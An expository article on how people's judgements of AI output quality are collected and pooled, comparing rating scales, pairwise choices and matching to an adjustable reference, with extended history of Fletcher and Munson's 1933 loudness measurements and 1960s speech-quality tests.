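# Matching to a reference and averaging over raters in human judgements of AI output quality

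## Three ways to ask people how good an AI output is

Human evaluation of AI output means showing people text, speech or images made by an AI system, asking them how good it is, and turning their answers into numbers. Evaluators rely on it where no answer key exists. Whether a summary reads well, for example, depends on how readers respond to it. The people who judge are called raters, whether they are paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users.

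In 1933 Harvey Fletcher and W. A. Munson measured a tone's loudness by finding the level at which a reference tone sounded equally loud, rather than by asking listeners for a score. They pooled the judgements of several listeners. Whether a similar method could work for AI outputs depends on what goes into a rating.

### What the judgements are for

The most visible use is comparing systems. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a public website, ranked 427 language models on 9,241,799 votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor writes a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The models in seventh to tenth place scored within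 two points of one another, and Arena treats models less than five points apart as statistically indistinguishable.

Developers also train models on human judgements, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the steps. Raters rank several outputs. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any output, and then adjust the original model until its outputs score higher. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a variant on AI agents, which send messages and take other actions for a user and can leak private details in the process. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared pairs of agent responses, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices. An automatic judge given those annotations then scored new responses during training, and small models trained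 on its scores came closer to human privacy norms.

Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often use a language model as the judge, but they still need human ratings to check its judgements. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 200 voice conversations in which a caller booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. Raters compared the conversations in pairs, and the majority vote on which agent had handled the task better served as the right answer. Agreement among the human raters was 84.2%. The best automatic judge reached 64.7%, slightly worse than a rule that always picks the shorter call.

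### One article, two summaries

Suppose a newspaper reports that a city will close a bridge for repairs, and two AI systems summarise the article. Summary A is short and accurate but leaves out the cost. Summary B reads better and includes the cost, but gives the wrong reopening date. An evaluator wants to know what a rater, Ines, thinks of them.

Ines can rate each output on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). She gives A a 4 and B a 3. The average of many raters' scores for an output is its mean opinion score. In *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment*, a review of how people judge images and video, Zhou, Amirpour and colleagues (2025) call the method simple and efficient but sensitive to context, so Ines's 4 may depend on what else she has just seen. They also describe a version in which the rater sees a reference beside the item and scores how far the item falls short of it. This version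 makes raters more sensitive to flaws, though they still answer with a number on a scale.

The evaluator can instead show Ines both summaries and ask which is better. She picks A. She doesn't need to decide what a score of 4 means, but her choice doesn't show whether both summaries are excellent or both are poor. Turning many such choices into scores takes a statistical model, commonly Bradley–Terry. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), raters scored and ranked the same machine-written summaries. Ranking was more reliable than scoring for coherence but not for repetition, where most scores were at the top mark of 7 because most summaries repeated nothing.

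The third way is to find a reference that Ines thinks is equally good. Say an editor writes a careful summary of the bridge article, then makes a series of worse versions, each missing one more fact than the last. Ines compares A with each version. She prefers the version missing one fact to A, but prefers A to the version missing five. When three facts are missing, she picks each about half the time, so that version is the match. We can then report that, for Ines, A is as good as the careful summary with three facts missing, which is a result anyone can check. B is harder to match because she would have to weigh a wrong date against missing facts, and she may not do that the same way twice.

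### Why two raters give different numbers

A second rater, Tom, gives summary A a 2 where Ines gave it a 4. A simple model separates the possible causes. Rater i, looking at output x, reports

f_i(q_i(x)) + ε

Here q_i(x) is the quality that rater i finds in x, which depends on what the rater notices and cares about. The function f_i describes how the rater turns that impression into a number. It increases, so a better impression gets a higher number (or, on a coarse scale, at least not a lower one). The last term, ε, is noise, meaning anything that changes the same rater's answer for the same output from one occasion to the next.

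Tom may have the same opinion of A as Ines but be a harder marker, with a different f_i. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, a theoretical paper prompted partly by conference reviewing, Wang and Shah (2018) give the example of a lenient reviewer whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose scores all lie between 0 and 0.4. Reviewers might also spread their scores differently, so that 0.2 and 0.3 from a moderate reviewer mean the same as 0.1 and 0.9 from an extreme one. Normalisation, which corrects raw ratings for such habits, usually assumes that each rater's scale needs only a shift, or a shift and a stretch, but real habits can be more complicated. John Langford, program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018).

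Or Tom may use the scale exactly as Ines does and think less of A, because he wanted to know the cost. Then the difference lies in q_i, and no correction of his scale should remove it. Züfle and colleagues ran into this limit with their automatic judges, which scored conversations on visibly different scales. They fitted a shift and a stretch for each judge on 32 conversations that already had human scores. On the flight calls, which were not used in the fitting, the better of two methods reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success from 1.44 to 0.19. But a shift and a positive stretch don't change how a judge ranks conversations, so the best judge's rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.32.

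Wang and Shah's own model has no q_i. They assume that each item has one true value and that reviewers differ only in how they report it. That may be fair for some tasks, but for a bridge summary it means assuming that Ines and Tom want the same things from the summary.

Tom's 2 could also be an accident that he would not repeat tomorrow. Such accidents are common. In a small study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, the figure was 17 of 29, which tossing a coin could easily produce. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports disagreement between different raters, with human graders' preferences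 differing on about 20–30% of the preference data. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but people who agree with themselves only two times in three will often disagree with each other even if their tastes are identical.

If noise pushed answers up as often as down, a large enough average would cancel it. But in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency pushed answers in particular directions in two datasets of the kind developers use for RLHF. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that shift might come from q_i, since careless raters may also hold different views from careful ones, and removing them removes both their noise and their views.

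The way of asking determines which of these terms affect the result. Because f_i is increasing, Ines gives A the higher number exactly when q_i(A) is greater than q_i(B), so her scoring habits have no effect on a pair comparison. They don't affect a match either, because any increasing f_i turns equal impressions into equal numbers, and she is evenly torn when the reference and A seem equally good to her, provided that her errors favour neither side. Both methods still depend on her q_i. So if Ines keeps choosing A and Tom keeps choosing B over many repetitions, they disagree about which summary is better, and neither scale use nor chance can explain the difference.

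Arena's four buttons mix absolute and comparative questions, so Chen and colleagues could track how the answers to each changed over time. To vote "both are bad", a voter has to decide whether either answer clears some threshold, while choosing left or right needs no threshold. They took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, that share rose even faster, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The share of "both are bad" votes also rose over time within the same voter, identified by network address. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their thresholds or began to look harder and notice more flaws, which in the model would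 be a change in q_i. Either way, the meaning of "bad" changed between 2023 and 2024, while "better" stayed consistent.

### What an average assumes

Even if all raters had the same habits and never wavered, averaging their scores would assume an interval scale, on which equal differences between the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. A thermometer has such a scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the step from 20 to 30. The categories "bad, poor, fair, good, excellent" are ordinal, which means they have an order and nothing more, like finishing places in a race. The evaluator assigns the numbers 1 to 5 to them, and *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out that any such assignment is one of infinitely many.

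The numbers assigned to the categories can decide which output wins. For example, three raters might call summary A good, good and good, and summary B excellent, excellent and bad. If bad counts as 1, good as 4 and excellent as 5, A wins with an average of 4 to B's 3.67. If excellent counts as 6 instead, B wins with an average of 4.33, although the categories keep their order and no rater has changed an answer. An evaluator who wants to use only the order can take the median, the middle answer, which also favours B. But with five categories, many outputs will share the same median.

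Even when the steps of a scale are equal, average ratings can rank two systems in the wrong order, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. Suppose a rater's impressions lie on a true interval scale, and the rater rounds each one up to a whole number. One system writes two texts worth 2.0 and 4.0 to this rater, and another writes two worth 2.1 and 3.1. The first system is better on average, 3.0 against 2.6. After rounding, the first system's scores are 2 and 4 and the second's are 3 and 4, so the worse system has the higher average, 3.5 against 3.0. Rounding can reverse the order only when the true gap is less than one step of the scale, as is often the case when a new system improves slightly on an old one. Evaluators also seldom defend the assumption of equal steps. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of papers on machine-written text in which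 31 of the 38 that used such scales treated them as interval, and only one gave a reason.

Wang and Shah show that scores can contain useful information beyond their order, although some researchers conclude that only the order is worth keeping. In their setup, two reviewers score one item each, and their scoring habits can be arbitrarily strange. The order within each reviewer's scores contains no information, because each gave only one. A rule that picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores still beats a coin toss on average. The gain can be tiny, and the proof assumes that each item has one true value.

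Matching avoids doing arithmetic on categories because its result is a setting of the reference, such as the number of missing facts or decibels. It could perhaps replace a score for summary A. Summary B was already hard to match with a reference that varied only in missing facts, and an essay or a picture can differ from any reference in many ways at once.

The evaluator's other question is whose judgements to average, and it applies to every way of asking because q_i never drops out. In an example from *LLM-Rubric* (2025), one judge's "disagree" and another's "strongly agree" average to "agree" on a four-point scale, though neither judge gave that answer. Adding raters makes the average more stable but doesn't bring it closer to their individual judgements. When raters scored coherence for *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, their agreement was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,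 but the split-half reliability of their averages was 0.96. Repeating that study would very likely produce the same averages, but it would not show whether the right people had been asked.

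## How Fletcher and Munson measured loudness in 1933

Loudness is much simpler to judge than the quality of a summary, but engineers around 1930 had no good way to measure it. Fletcher and Munson (1933), in *Loudness, Its Definition, Measurement and Calculation*, pointed out that the meaning of words such as "soft" and "very loud" depends on who is using them. Intensity, the physical strength of a sound, isn't a good measure of loudness either, because a bass drum needs many times the intensity of a flute to sound equally loud. One of the two men had suggested in 1921 that engineers measure loudness in decibels above the faintest audible level, but later data showed that this didn't work either. Decibels express ratios of intensity, so 10 more decibels means ten times the intensity, and 20 more means a hundred times.

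### Loudness level

Fletcher and Munson's paper defines the loudness level of any sound as the level in decibels of a 1,000-hertz tone that sounds equally loud. If a factory hum sounds as loud as a 60-decibel reference tone, the hum has a loudness level of 60, whatever its own intensity. The unit was later named the phon. The definition also requires the listener to face a small source one metre away and use both ears, because the way a person listens affects the result.

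The reference tone was practical because it is easy to specify and lies in the middle of the range of frequencies people hear. Its usable levels also run from barely audible to about 120 decibels, where a listener begins to feel the sound, so almost any other sound matches it in loudness at some level.

For the scale's zero, Fletcher and Munson chose a round physical number, 10⁻¹⁶ watts per square centimetre, which is near the limit of good hearing. The faintest 1,000-cycle tone that people can hear had seemed the logical choice, but they decided against it because it varies with the person, the person's age and the way the tone is presented. A fixed intensity meant that the zero didn't depend on which observers they tested. Their own observers could on average just hear the reference tone at 3 decibels above it.

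The match still depends on people, because the reference must sound equally loud to a "typical listener". Fletcher and Munson wrote that the only way to find out what the typical listener hears is to test a number of observers with normal hearing. The typical listener is then someone who would give the same results as the average of a large number of these observers. This makes the typical listener a standard rater, a notional person whose judgements equal a population's average.

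### Why the observers did not turn the control

In the method of adjustment, the listener turns a control until the two sounds seem equal, which the definition almost seems to describe. In an appendix on procedure, Fletcher and Munson reported that letting observers handle the controls "introduced undesirable factors", even when the controls had no markings, but they didn't list the factors. The problem grew as the same people served for longer.

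In a more recent study, *Robustness of an Equal Loudness Paradigm to Stimuli, Environment and Participants*, Geluykens, Müllner and colleagues (2025) had listeners adjust a steady noise until it seemed as loud as a recording of outdoor sound. In earlier tests of this kind, the final setting had differed by more than 4 decibels depending on whether the listener turned the noise up from a quiet level or down from a loud one. The researchers therefore had each listener make every match twice, starting once from 16 decibels below the recording and once from 16 decibels above.

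In 1933 the experimenters used the method of constant stimuli, in which observers judge pairs of tones at levels set by the experimenter, who then computes the match from their answers. The observers sat in a soundproof booth, wearing headphones. They heard the test tone and then the reference tone, each for one second. After a one-second pause the pair was repeated, and each observer pressed a switch to indicate whether the reference was louder or softer. They could not answer "equal". The observers could not see one another's switches, and the experimenters recorded the answers outside the booth.

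For each test tone, the experimenters paired each of three levels of the tone with nine levels of the reference. They played the 27 combinations in random order, so remembering an earlier answer would have been of little use. Each observer judged every combination three times, making 81 judgements. Observers worked for at most five minutes at a stretch, which allowed about fifteen judgements, and made no more than 150 in a day. The experimenters also tracked how widely each person's answers scattered, since growing scatter might be a sign of mental fatigue.

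The length of the tones was a compromise, because a loud tone takes nearly 0.3 seconds to reach its full loudness and one that lasts more than a second can tire the ear. The equipment faded each tone in and out over about a tenth of a second, because starting or stopping a loud sound abruptly adds a distracting burst of sound.

The observer therefore only had to say which of two sounds was louder. This made the experiment a series of pair comparisons, like Ines's choices between summary A and the editor's versions of the bridge article. The comparisons produced a match because one sound in each pair was a reference whose level the experimenters knew and could change in regular steps.

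### One tone and three observers

Fletcher and Munson printed a data sheet showing how three observers (CK, AS and DH) compared a low tone of 125 cycles with the reference. Levels are given as voltages across the headphones, in decibels above or below one volt. When the low tone was at its loudest, +9.8 decibels, the reference ranged from +6 down to −26 decibels in steps of 4. The sheet shows in how many of three runs each observer called the reference louder.

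| Reference level (dB) | CK | AS | DH | All three, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| +2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| −2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| −6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| −10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| −14 and below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The match is the level at which the reference would be judged louder half the time, or 4.5 times out of 9. It was judged louder five times at −6 and three times at −10, so the match lies a quarter of the way from −6 to −10, at about −7 decibels. Calculated separately for each observer, the match is about −11 for CK, −7 for AS and 0 for DH. These individual figures are rough because each is based on three answers per level, and the one for DH leaves out a stray answer at −10.

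The pooled column makes the observers look less sure than they were. Its count falls gradually over 16 decibels, from nine wins at +2 to none at −14, but CK and AS each went from always choosing the reference to never choosing it within 8 decibels. Apart from the stray answer, DH switched completely between +2 and −2. Much of the apparent uncertainty comes from combining people who switched at different levels.

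The eleven observers together made 297 judgements of this tone at this level (11 people × 3 runs × 9 reference levels). The median, taken as the group's point of equal loudness, was −4.4 decibels. Fletcher and Munson put the probable error of such results at between 1 and 2 decibels, so a repeat measurement would have about an even chance of falling within that distance of the first. None of the three observers on the sheet had a match within 2 decibels of the median.

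CK and DH differed by about 11 decibels, so DH needed a reference more than twelve times as powerful as CK's to match the same low tone. This difference doesn't seem to be due to chance. The sheet covers nine runs, three at each level of the low tone. In each run, CK called the reference louder at least as often as AS did, and AS at least as often as DH, with only two ties. In total, CK called the reference louder 48 times out of 81, AS 40 times and DH 31 times.

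The observers' answers were also often inconsistent, particularly when the tones were quiet. A consistent observer's answers should switch only once as the reference gets softer. One run in nine broke this rule at the loudest setting of the low tone, three did at the middle setting, and seven did at the quietest. In one of those seven, CK judged the low tone louder than the loudest reference in the set. The three observers still kept their order at this setting.

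Fletcher and Munson saw the same pattern across their whole group, with each observer's results varying less around that observer's own average than the observers' averages varied around the group's. They concluded that estimating the average normal ear more closely would require more observers. More judgements from the same eleven would have made each person's match more exact without making the group more representative.

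In the earlier model, observers differ consistently in q_i, which here is the loudness each person hears. Some of this difference probably arose before the sound reached the eardrum. When Fletcher and Munson calibrated their headphones against a loudspeaker, they noted that one person's result would differ considerably from the average curve. They considered these differences real and attributed them to the sizes and shapes of people's ear canals. The average curve was still useful to a telephone engineer designing for many people, but it would not have predicted what CK or DH would hear.

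### Errors that all the observers might share

An average can also be wrong in a way that adding observers won't correct. *Comparison of different psychoacoustic techniques to measure loudness functions*, a review with new experiments, describes how matches drift towards the middle of the range of levels the experimenter offers. The drift is larger when the two sounds differ more in pitch. Fletcher and Munson had to choose the range before they knew where the match was. For the low tone at +9.8 decibels, the middle of the range was −10 and the tones were three octaves apart, so the true match may have been somewhat higher than −4.4.

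*Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* reports a related bias. Participants compared probe tones with preset comparison tones, and the quieter the probe, the more they overestimated its loudness. People also tend to hear the second of two identical tones as slightly louder, and in Fletcher and Munson's 1933 measurements the reference always came second.

Later experimenters have kept the forced choice but changed how they set the levels. In *Spectro-Temporal Weighting of Loudness*, listeners matched three bands of noise with one another. A computer lowered the adjustable noise whenever the listener called it louder and raised it whenever they called it softer, so that it settled around the point where each answer was equally likely. The computer started the adjustable noise 10 decibels too high in some series and 10 too low in others, mixed the series together,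 and randomised which noise came first. Each noise also served as the reference in turn. Someone matching summaries or pictures could copy most of these precautions.

### From equally loud to twice as loud

A match shows that two sounds are equally loud, but not how loud either is. A sound with a loudness level of 80 is louder than one with a level of 40, but the matches don't show that it is twice as loud. Likewise, if Ines finds summary A of the bridge article as good as the version with three facts missing, and another summary as good as the version with six missing, that doesn't show that the second summary is twice as bad.

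Fletcher and Munson wanted a magnitude, which they called loudness, so that they could calculate the loudness of a complex sound from its parts. To find the function, G, that converts loudness level into loudness, they assumed that loudness depends on the total number of nerve impulses reaching the brain each second. If so, a tone heard with two ears should be twice as loud as the same tone heard with one. Two equally loud tones far apart in pitch should also be twice as loud together as either alone, because they excite different nerve endings.

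With that assumption, matches can build a scale. Let a tone at loudness level 0 have a loudness of 1. Play two such tones together, far apart in pitch, and find the reference tone that matches the pair. Its loudness must be 2. Then take two tones that are each as loud as this new reference, play them together and find their match, which must have a loudness of 4. Repeating the step gives 8, 16 and so on, and a smooth curve through the points gives the values in between. In symbols, if n equally loud tones don't interfere with one another, then

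G(L) = n × G(L_k)

where L_k is the loudness level of each tone and L is the level of the reference that matches them all together. Every L in this procedure comes from listeners, but the rule that two tones make twice the loudness comes from the theory.

Fletcher and Munson collected three sets of matches of this kind: one ear against two, single tones against pairs, and single tones against groups of ten. They chose one function to fit all three sets and judged the fit good enough to justify their approach. This is some evidence for the theory, since the sets could have required quite different functions.

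Their other checks were less decisive. They found that two tones that sounded equally loud with both ears usually still did with one, and took this to agree with the idea that closing an ear halves loudness. But they would have found the same if closing an ear cut all loudness by a third. They also compared their function with experiments in which people judged directly when a sound became, say, half as loud. It agreed remarkably well with one set of results and very poorly with another. They didn't use such experiments to choose G because the results contradicted each other.

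Fletcher and Munson took a sound to be twice as loud with two ears as with one. By their calculation, a sound with a loudness level of 79 drops to 70 when the listener uses only one ear, so 9 decibels correspond to a doubling of loudness. If a second ear made sounds only 1.5 times as loud, the same 9 decibels would correspond to a factor of 1.5, and a doubling would take about 15. In *Fletcher and loudness*, a conference review of Fletcher's work, Humes (1995) judged that the 1933 account had held up remarkably well, including the adding of loudness across the ears. But later headphone studies have mostly found that a second ear makes sounds somewhat less than twice as loud.

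### The hum of a dynamo

Fletcher and Munson illustrated the calculation with a five-tone hum, such as a dynamo might make, and the same hum amplified by 30 decibels.

| Tone (cycles per second) | Original intensity (dB) | Share of original loudness | Share after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 3 | 7,440 |
| 180 | 45 | 197 | 3,740 |
| 300 | 40 | 360 | 2,010 |
| 540 | 30 | 252 | 1,000 |
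| 1,200 | 25 | 197 | 1,880 |
| Total loudness | | 1,009 | 16,070 |
| Loudness level | | 40 | 79 |

In the original hum, the 60-cycle tone is the most intense of the five but contributes almost nothing to the loudness, because the ear is very insensitive to faint low tones. The five tones' shares of the loudness add up to 1,009, and a reference tone with that loudness has a level of 40.

Amplification raises the 60-cycle tone's share to nearly half the loudness, because low tones grow louder faster than high ones as their intensity rises. The tones also begin to mask one another, each partly drowning out the next one up in pitch. Without masking, their loudness would add up to 31,440, about twice the calculated total. The final loudness is sixteen times the original, although the loudness level rises only from 40 to 79.

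These figures are calculated. Fletcher and Munson also compared calculated loudness levels with observers' matches for many complex tones, and the two often agreed to within a few decibels. Agreement was worst for a buzzing tone with 26 components, which they calculated at a level of 74 and observers matched at 85. They suspected that the observations were partly at fault, but did not repeat the tests because they took so much work.

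### The sone

In 1936 the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced a unit of loudness, the sone, defined as the loudness of a 1,000-cycle tone at 40 decibels. After reviewing the evidence, Stevens (1955) concluded that for the typical listener the loudness of this tone is roughly proportional to its intensity raised to the power 0.3. Adding 10 decibels multiplies the intensity by 10, and 10 to the power 0.3 is almost exactly 2, so loudness doubles with every 10 phons. The 1933 function has nearly the same slope. At levels of 46, 56, 66, 76 and 86, its values are 1,640, 3,310, 6,420, 12,400 and 27,200, so they about double at each step.

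Much of the support for the sone came from experiments that asked listeners to judge loudness directly, either by giving each sound a number or by finding a level that seemed twice or half as loud as another. These judgements aren't fully consistent. *Considerations in modeling the nonlinearity of human hearing for loudness perception* (Becker, Sottek and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1953 experiment in which doubling and halving produced significantly different scales, especially for quiet sounds.

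They also went back to results that the acoustician Eberhard Zwicker published in 1958. Starting from 40 phons, Zwicker's listeners needed on average about 11 more decibels before a tone seemed twice as loud, and the gap from the usual rule of 10 decibels grew with further doublings. The usual rule gives a sound at 80 phons a loudness of 16 sones, while a curve through Zwicker's averages gives 9.8. Two international standards stay close to the usual rule, but a third, from the standards body Ecma, follows the listening data more closely and gives much lower values for loud sounds. Becker and colleagues warn that engineers can't directly compare loudness values calculated under different standards. By Zwicker's averages, a sound that matches the reference at 79 decibels is less than ten times as loud as one that matches it at 40, whereas Fletcher and Munson had calculated that it was sixteen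 times as loud.

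## The case for matching outputs to an adjustable reference

Engineers who disagree about how many sones a loud sound has can still agree on which 1,000-hertz tone matches it. Supporters of matching want the same kind of agreement about the quality of AI output. The rater does not have to give a number, and the result is a setting of the reference, which another laboratory can reproduce with its own equipment and listeners.

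Scores are less consistent from one test to another. Pia (2026), in *Design Choices and Effective Evaluation of Modern Speech and Audio Codecs*, compared two tests of the same speech codecs, programs that compress speech and then rebuild it. In one test, 29 listeners rated the codecs in a laboratory, and in the other, 34 rated them online. The two groups largely agreed on which codecs sounded better, with a correlation of 0.93 between their average scores. But the averages for the same codec typically differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

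### What cancels and what doesn't

In the earlier model, rater i reports f_i(q_i(x)) + ε: the quality found in x, passed through the rater's scoring habits, plus noise. Write r(s) for the reference at setting s. The rater prefers the reference when

f_i(q_i(r(s))) + ε₁ > f_i(q_i(x)) + ε₂

At the match this happens half the time. If the errors favour neither side, the two f_i terms must then be equal. In a comparison the rater doesn't have to round anything to a category, so equal f_i terms mean equal impressions:

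q_i(r(s)) = q_i(x)

The match does not depend on the function f_i. Suppose Ines and a stricter colleague both find summary A of the bridge article exactly as good as the editor's version with three facts missing. Ines would give both texts a 4 and her colleague would give both a 2, but the two raters would report the same match, at three missing facts.

Some differences in q_i cancel too. If a rater minds every flaw twice as much as Ines does, that rater thinks less of both the summary and the reference, so the match stays at three.

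Matching doesn't cancel differences in what raters care about. Tom wanted to know the cost of the repairs, which summary A leaves out, so his match might be the version with five facts missing. He would then prefer the version with four missing to summary A, while Ines prefers summary A. Apart from error, two people whose matches differ would always rank some pair of texts differently, whereas their scores may differ only because one of them is a harder marker.

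However, a match doesn't show whether either text is good enough. Ines and her colleague could agree that three facts are missing even if one of them thinks both texts are useless.

All this assumes that the rater treats the two items alike and that errors favour neither. Speech experiments in the 1960s showed that this assumption can easily fail.

### From equal loudness to equal liking

Munson extended matching from loudness to quality. In 1962 he and John E. Karlin described the isopreference method for rating telephone circuits, in which two signals are "isopreferent" if listeners like them equally. Their reference was a voice, live or on tape, with a variable amount of random noise added. They also varied the test signal, and drew contours through the combinations of speech level and noise level that listeners liked equally. A circuit's rating was the reference setting that listeners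 liked as much as the circuit at its best loudness.

E. H. Rothauser tried to repeat some of these tests and found more scatter than he expected. In *Speech Quality Measurements*, Rothauser, Eier and colleagues (1965) attributed the scatter to changes in loudness. Judgements were consistent when the experimenters moved along a contour in small steps, but became very inconsistent when the levels jumped between very low and very high, because the unexpected and sometimes painful loudness annoyed most listeners. The group therefore fixed each signal at the loudness listeners liked best and varied only the noise in the reference.

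The rest of the procedure resembled the 1933 method of constant stimuli, except that listeners judged preference instead of loudness. They heard five seconds of the test signal, five seconds of the reference, and then both again. They had ten seconds to choose the one they would prefer as a source of information. They couldn't call a tie and didn't have to give a reason. A run had about 15 such pairs, and the amount of noise in the reference varied at random between pairs. The match was the reference's ratio of speech to noise, in decibels, at which half the listeners preferred the reference. A high ratio means little noise, so a better test signal has a higher match.

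Engineers had previously judged speech systems by intelligibility, the share of words that listeners understand. By 1965 many systems scored close to 100%, so intelligibility could no longer distinguish them. Listeners also don't always prefer the more intelligible speech. They heard a vocoder, a machine that analyses speech and builds an artificial version of it, in several settings. They preferred the setting with natural pitch to one with a fixed pitch, though they understood about 65% of isolated words with natural pitch and 69% with fixed pitch.

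### Five requirements for a reference

A pure tone was an obvious reference for loudness, but nothing so obvious exists for speech quality. Rothauser and colleagues listed five things that a good reference needs:

1. Its quality can vary from high fidelity down to very poor, so that every test signal has a match well inside the range.
2. It resembles the test signals, because people judge more reliably when the comparison is easy.
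3. Its definition is exact, and any laboratory can reproduce it simply and reliably.
4. Its quality is easy to measure.
5. Engineers can easily interpret it.

Resemblance was the awkward one. The group conceded that no theory could settle in advance which flaws a given reference could stand in for. They chose random noise as the flaw because it is easy to measure and shape, and then compared two ways of applying it. With s(t) for clean speech, n(t) for noise and k for the control that sets the amount, the two references were

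additive: s(t) + k·n(t)

multiplicative: s(t)·[1 + k·n(t)]

Additive noise is simple to make, but it continues through the pauses between words. Once listeners got used to it, most heard clean speech and a separate hiss, which is not how a bad vocoder sounds. The ratio of speech to noise was also hard to measure precisely, because the group could measure the noise to within about 0.2 decibels but the speech only to within about 3 decibels.

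Multiplicative noise gets louder and softer with the voice and stops in the pauses, so listeners can't separate the noise from the voice. The ratio of noise to speech depends only on k, whatever the level of the speech. Multiplicative noise met the requirements better, and listeners' matches varied less on average. Even so, at the end of its first year the group still had no reference it would call ideal.

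### How well the matches held up

Using two references let the group check whether quality behaves like a single quantity, which they could not have done with one. They first matched the references with each other, which gave a curve showing how much additive noise is as bad as a given amount of multiplicative noise. They then matched four test signals with each reference separately. Two were vocoder settings, one was speech without its high frequencies, and one was speech without its low frequencies. If quality does behave like a single quantity, each signal's two matches should together give a point on the curve.

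For a small trained group, all four signals came within 2 decibels of it. For about 40 untrained listeners, the filtered signals did but the vocoder signals didn't. Rothauser and colleagues suggested that the vocoder still sounded strange to these listeners when they heard the multiplicative reference, which came first, and that they had grown used to it by the time they heard the additive reference. This is plausible, but they had no data to test it.

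Individual listeners differed much as Fletcher and Munson's observers had. Their matches for the same signal covered a range of about 10 decibels, while each person's own answers were uncertain by only about 2 either way. The group also gave a formula for what happens when an experimenter pools everyone's votes before computing the match:

σ²(pooled votes) = σ²(between listeners) + σ²(within a listener)

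Each σ² is a variance, a measure of spread. Pooling barely changes the group's match, but it mixes the two kinds of spread.

The order in which listeners heard the references also caused errors. Listeners switched their preference at one setting when the experimenters improved the reference step by step, and at another when they worsened it step by step. This lag, called hysteresis, averaged 2 to 3 decibels and reached 4 to 6. Presenting the references in random order eliminated it. In six tests, whether the previous reference had been good or bad made practically no difference to the answers close to the match.

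Listeners also tended to favour whichever sample they heard last. In ordinary runs the effect was very small, perhaps because the test signal stayed the same throughout and listeners formed a stable idea of it. When both signals varied from pair to pair, the bias was about 2 decibels for the two noise references and as much as 4 to 5 decibels in other combinations. Raters who see a new pair of AI outputs every time are in this second situation, and an evaluator can reduce the bias by shuffling which output comes last.

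Shuffling could not fix the effect of practice. At the start, listeners' matches for the best and worst of the four test signals were 6 to 10 decibels apart. After two to three months and about 30 tests, the gap had shrunk to 3 to 4 decibels, although the signals mostly kept their order. Listeners had apparently got used to the flaws. The group could not say when a listener counted as trained, because the results never settled.

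The Vienna result is a serious problem for the claim that matches are reproducible, because the comparisons themselves drifted, which in the model is a change in q_i. On Arena, the meaning of "both are bad" drifted over time, but the choice between two models stayed stable. People who rate AI outputs for a living may well drift in a similar way to the Vienna raters, and two laboratories with the same reference could then get different matches because one has more experienced raters.

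### When the rater turns the control

Settings can be presented in random order only if the experimenter chooses them. In the method of adjustment the rater chooses them, and a different bias appears. Stevens and Greenbaum showed in *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* (1966) that people narrow the range of whatever they control. In one experiment, ten observers heard a noise and then switched off a red light when it seemed to have been on for as long as the noise. On average, they left the light on for 0.34 seconds after a 0.3-second noise and for 4.09 seconds after a 5-second noise.

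The bias reverses when the rater adjusts the other quantity. Suppose that the true relation between two quantities is a line with slope s, and that people shrink the range of their adjustments by a factor r, which is less than 1. The line through their answers has slope r·s if they adjust the quantity on the vertical axis and s/r if they adjust the one on the horizontal axis. The geometric mean of the two slopes, the square root of their product, is s.

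As a remedy, Stevens and Greenbaum recommended collecting matches in both directions and taking the geometric mean. They warned that this may not work exactly, because people may not flatten both adjustments by the same factor. The gap between the two lines usually grows as the match gets harder. It was slight when 19 observers matched a tone with a fairly narrow band of noise, two sounds that are easy to compare.

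Judging a summary against a series of worse summaries is surely harder than that. Raters who picked the matching version themselves would probably place the best summaries too low and the worst too high. An evaluator could collect matches in the other direction by fixing one of the editor's versions and asking raters to find its equal among many AI summaries.

Scores are also subject to the regression effect. Stevens and Greenbaum treated giving a number as a kind of matching in which the rater adjusts the number. For one of their listeners, loudness grew as the 0.4 power of sound pressure when he assigned numbers to noises, and as the 0.9 power when he adjusted noises to fit given numbers. The regression effect is therefore a reason to be careful with adjustment, but not to prefer scores.

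### Adjustable references today

Speech engineers still use a multiplicative reference, the modulated noise reference unit (MNRU). The International Telecommunication Union's current specification, *Modulated Noise Reference Unit (MNRU)* (2023), extended the digital version to speech with the full range of audible frequencies. It also shaped the noise like an average speech spectrum, which reduces the noise's energy at high frequencies and makes the damage more representative.

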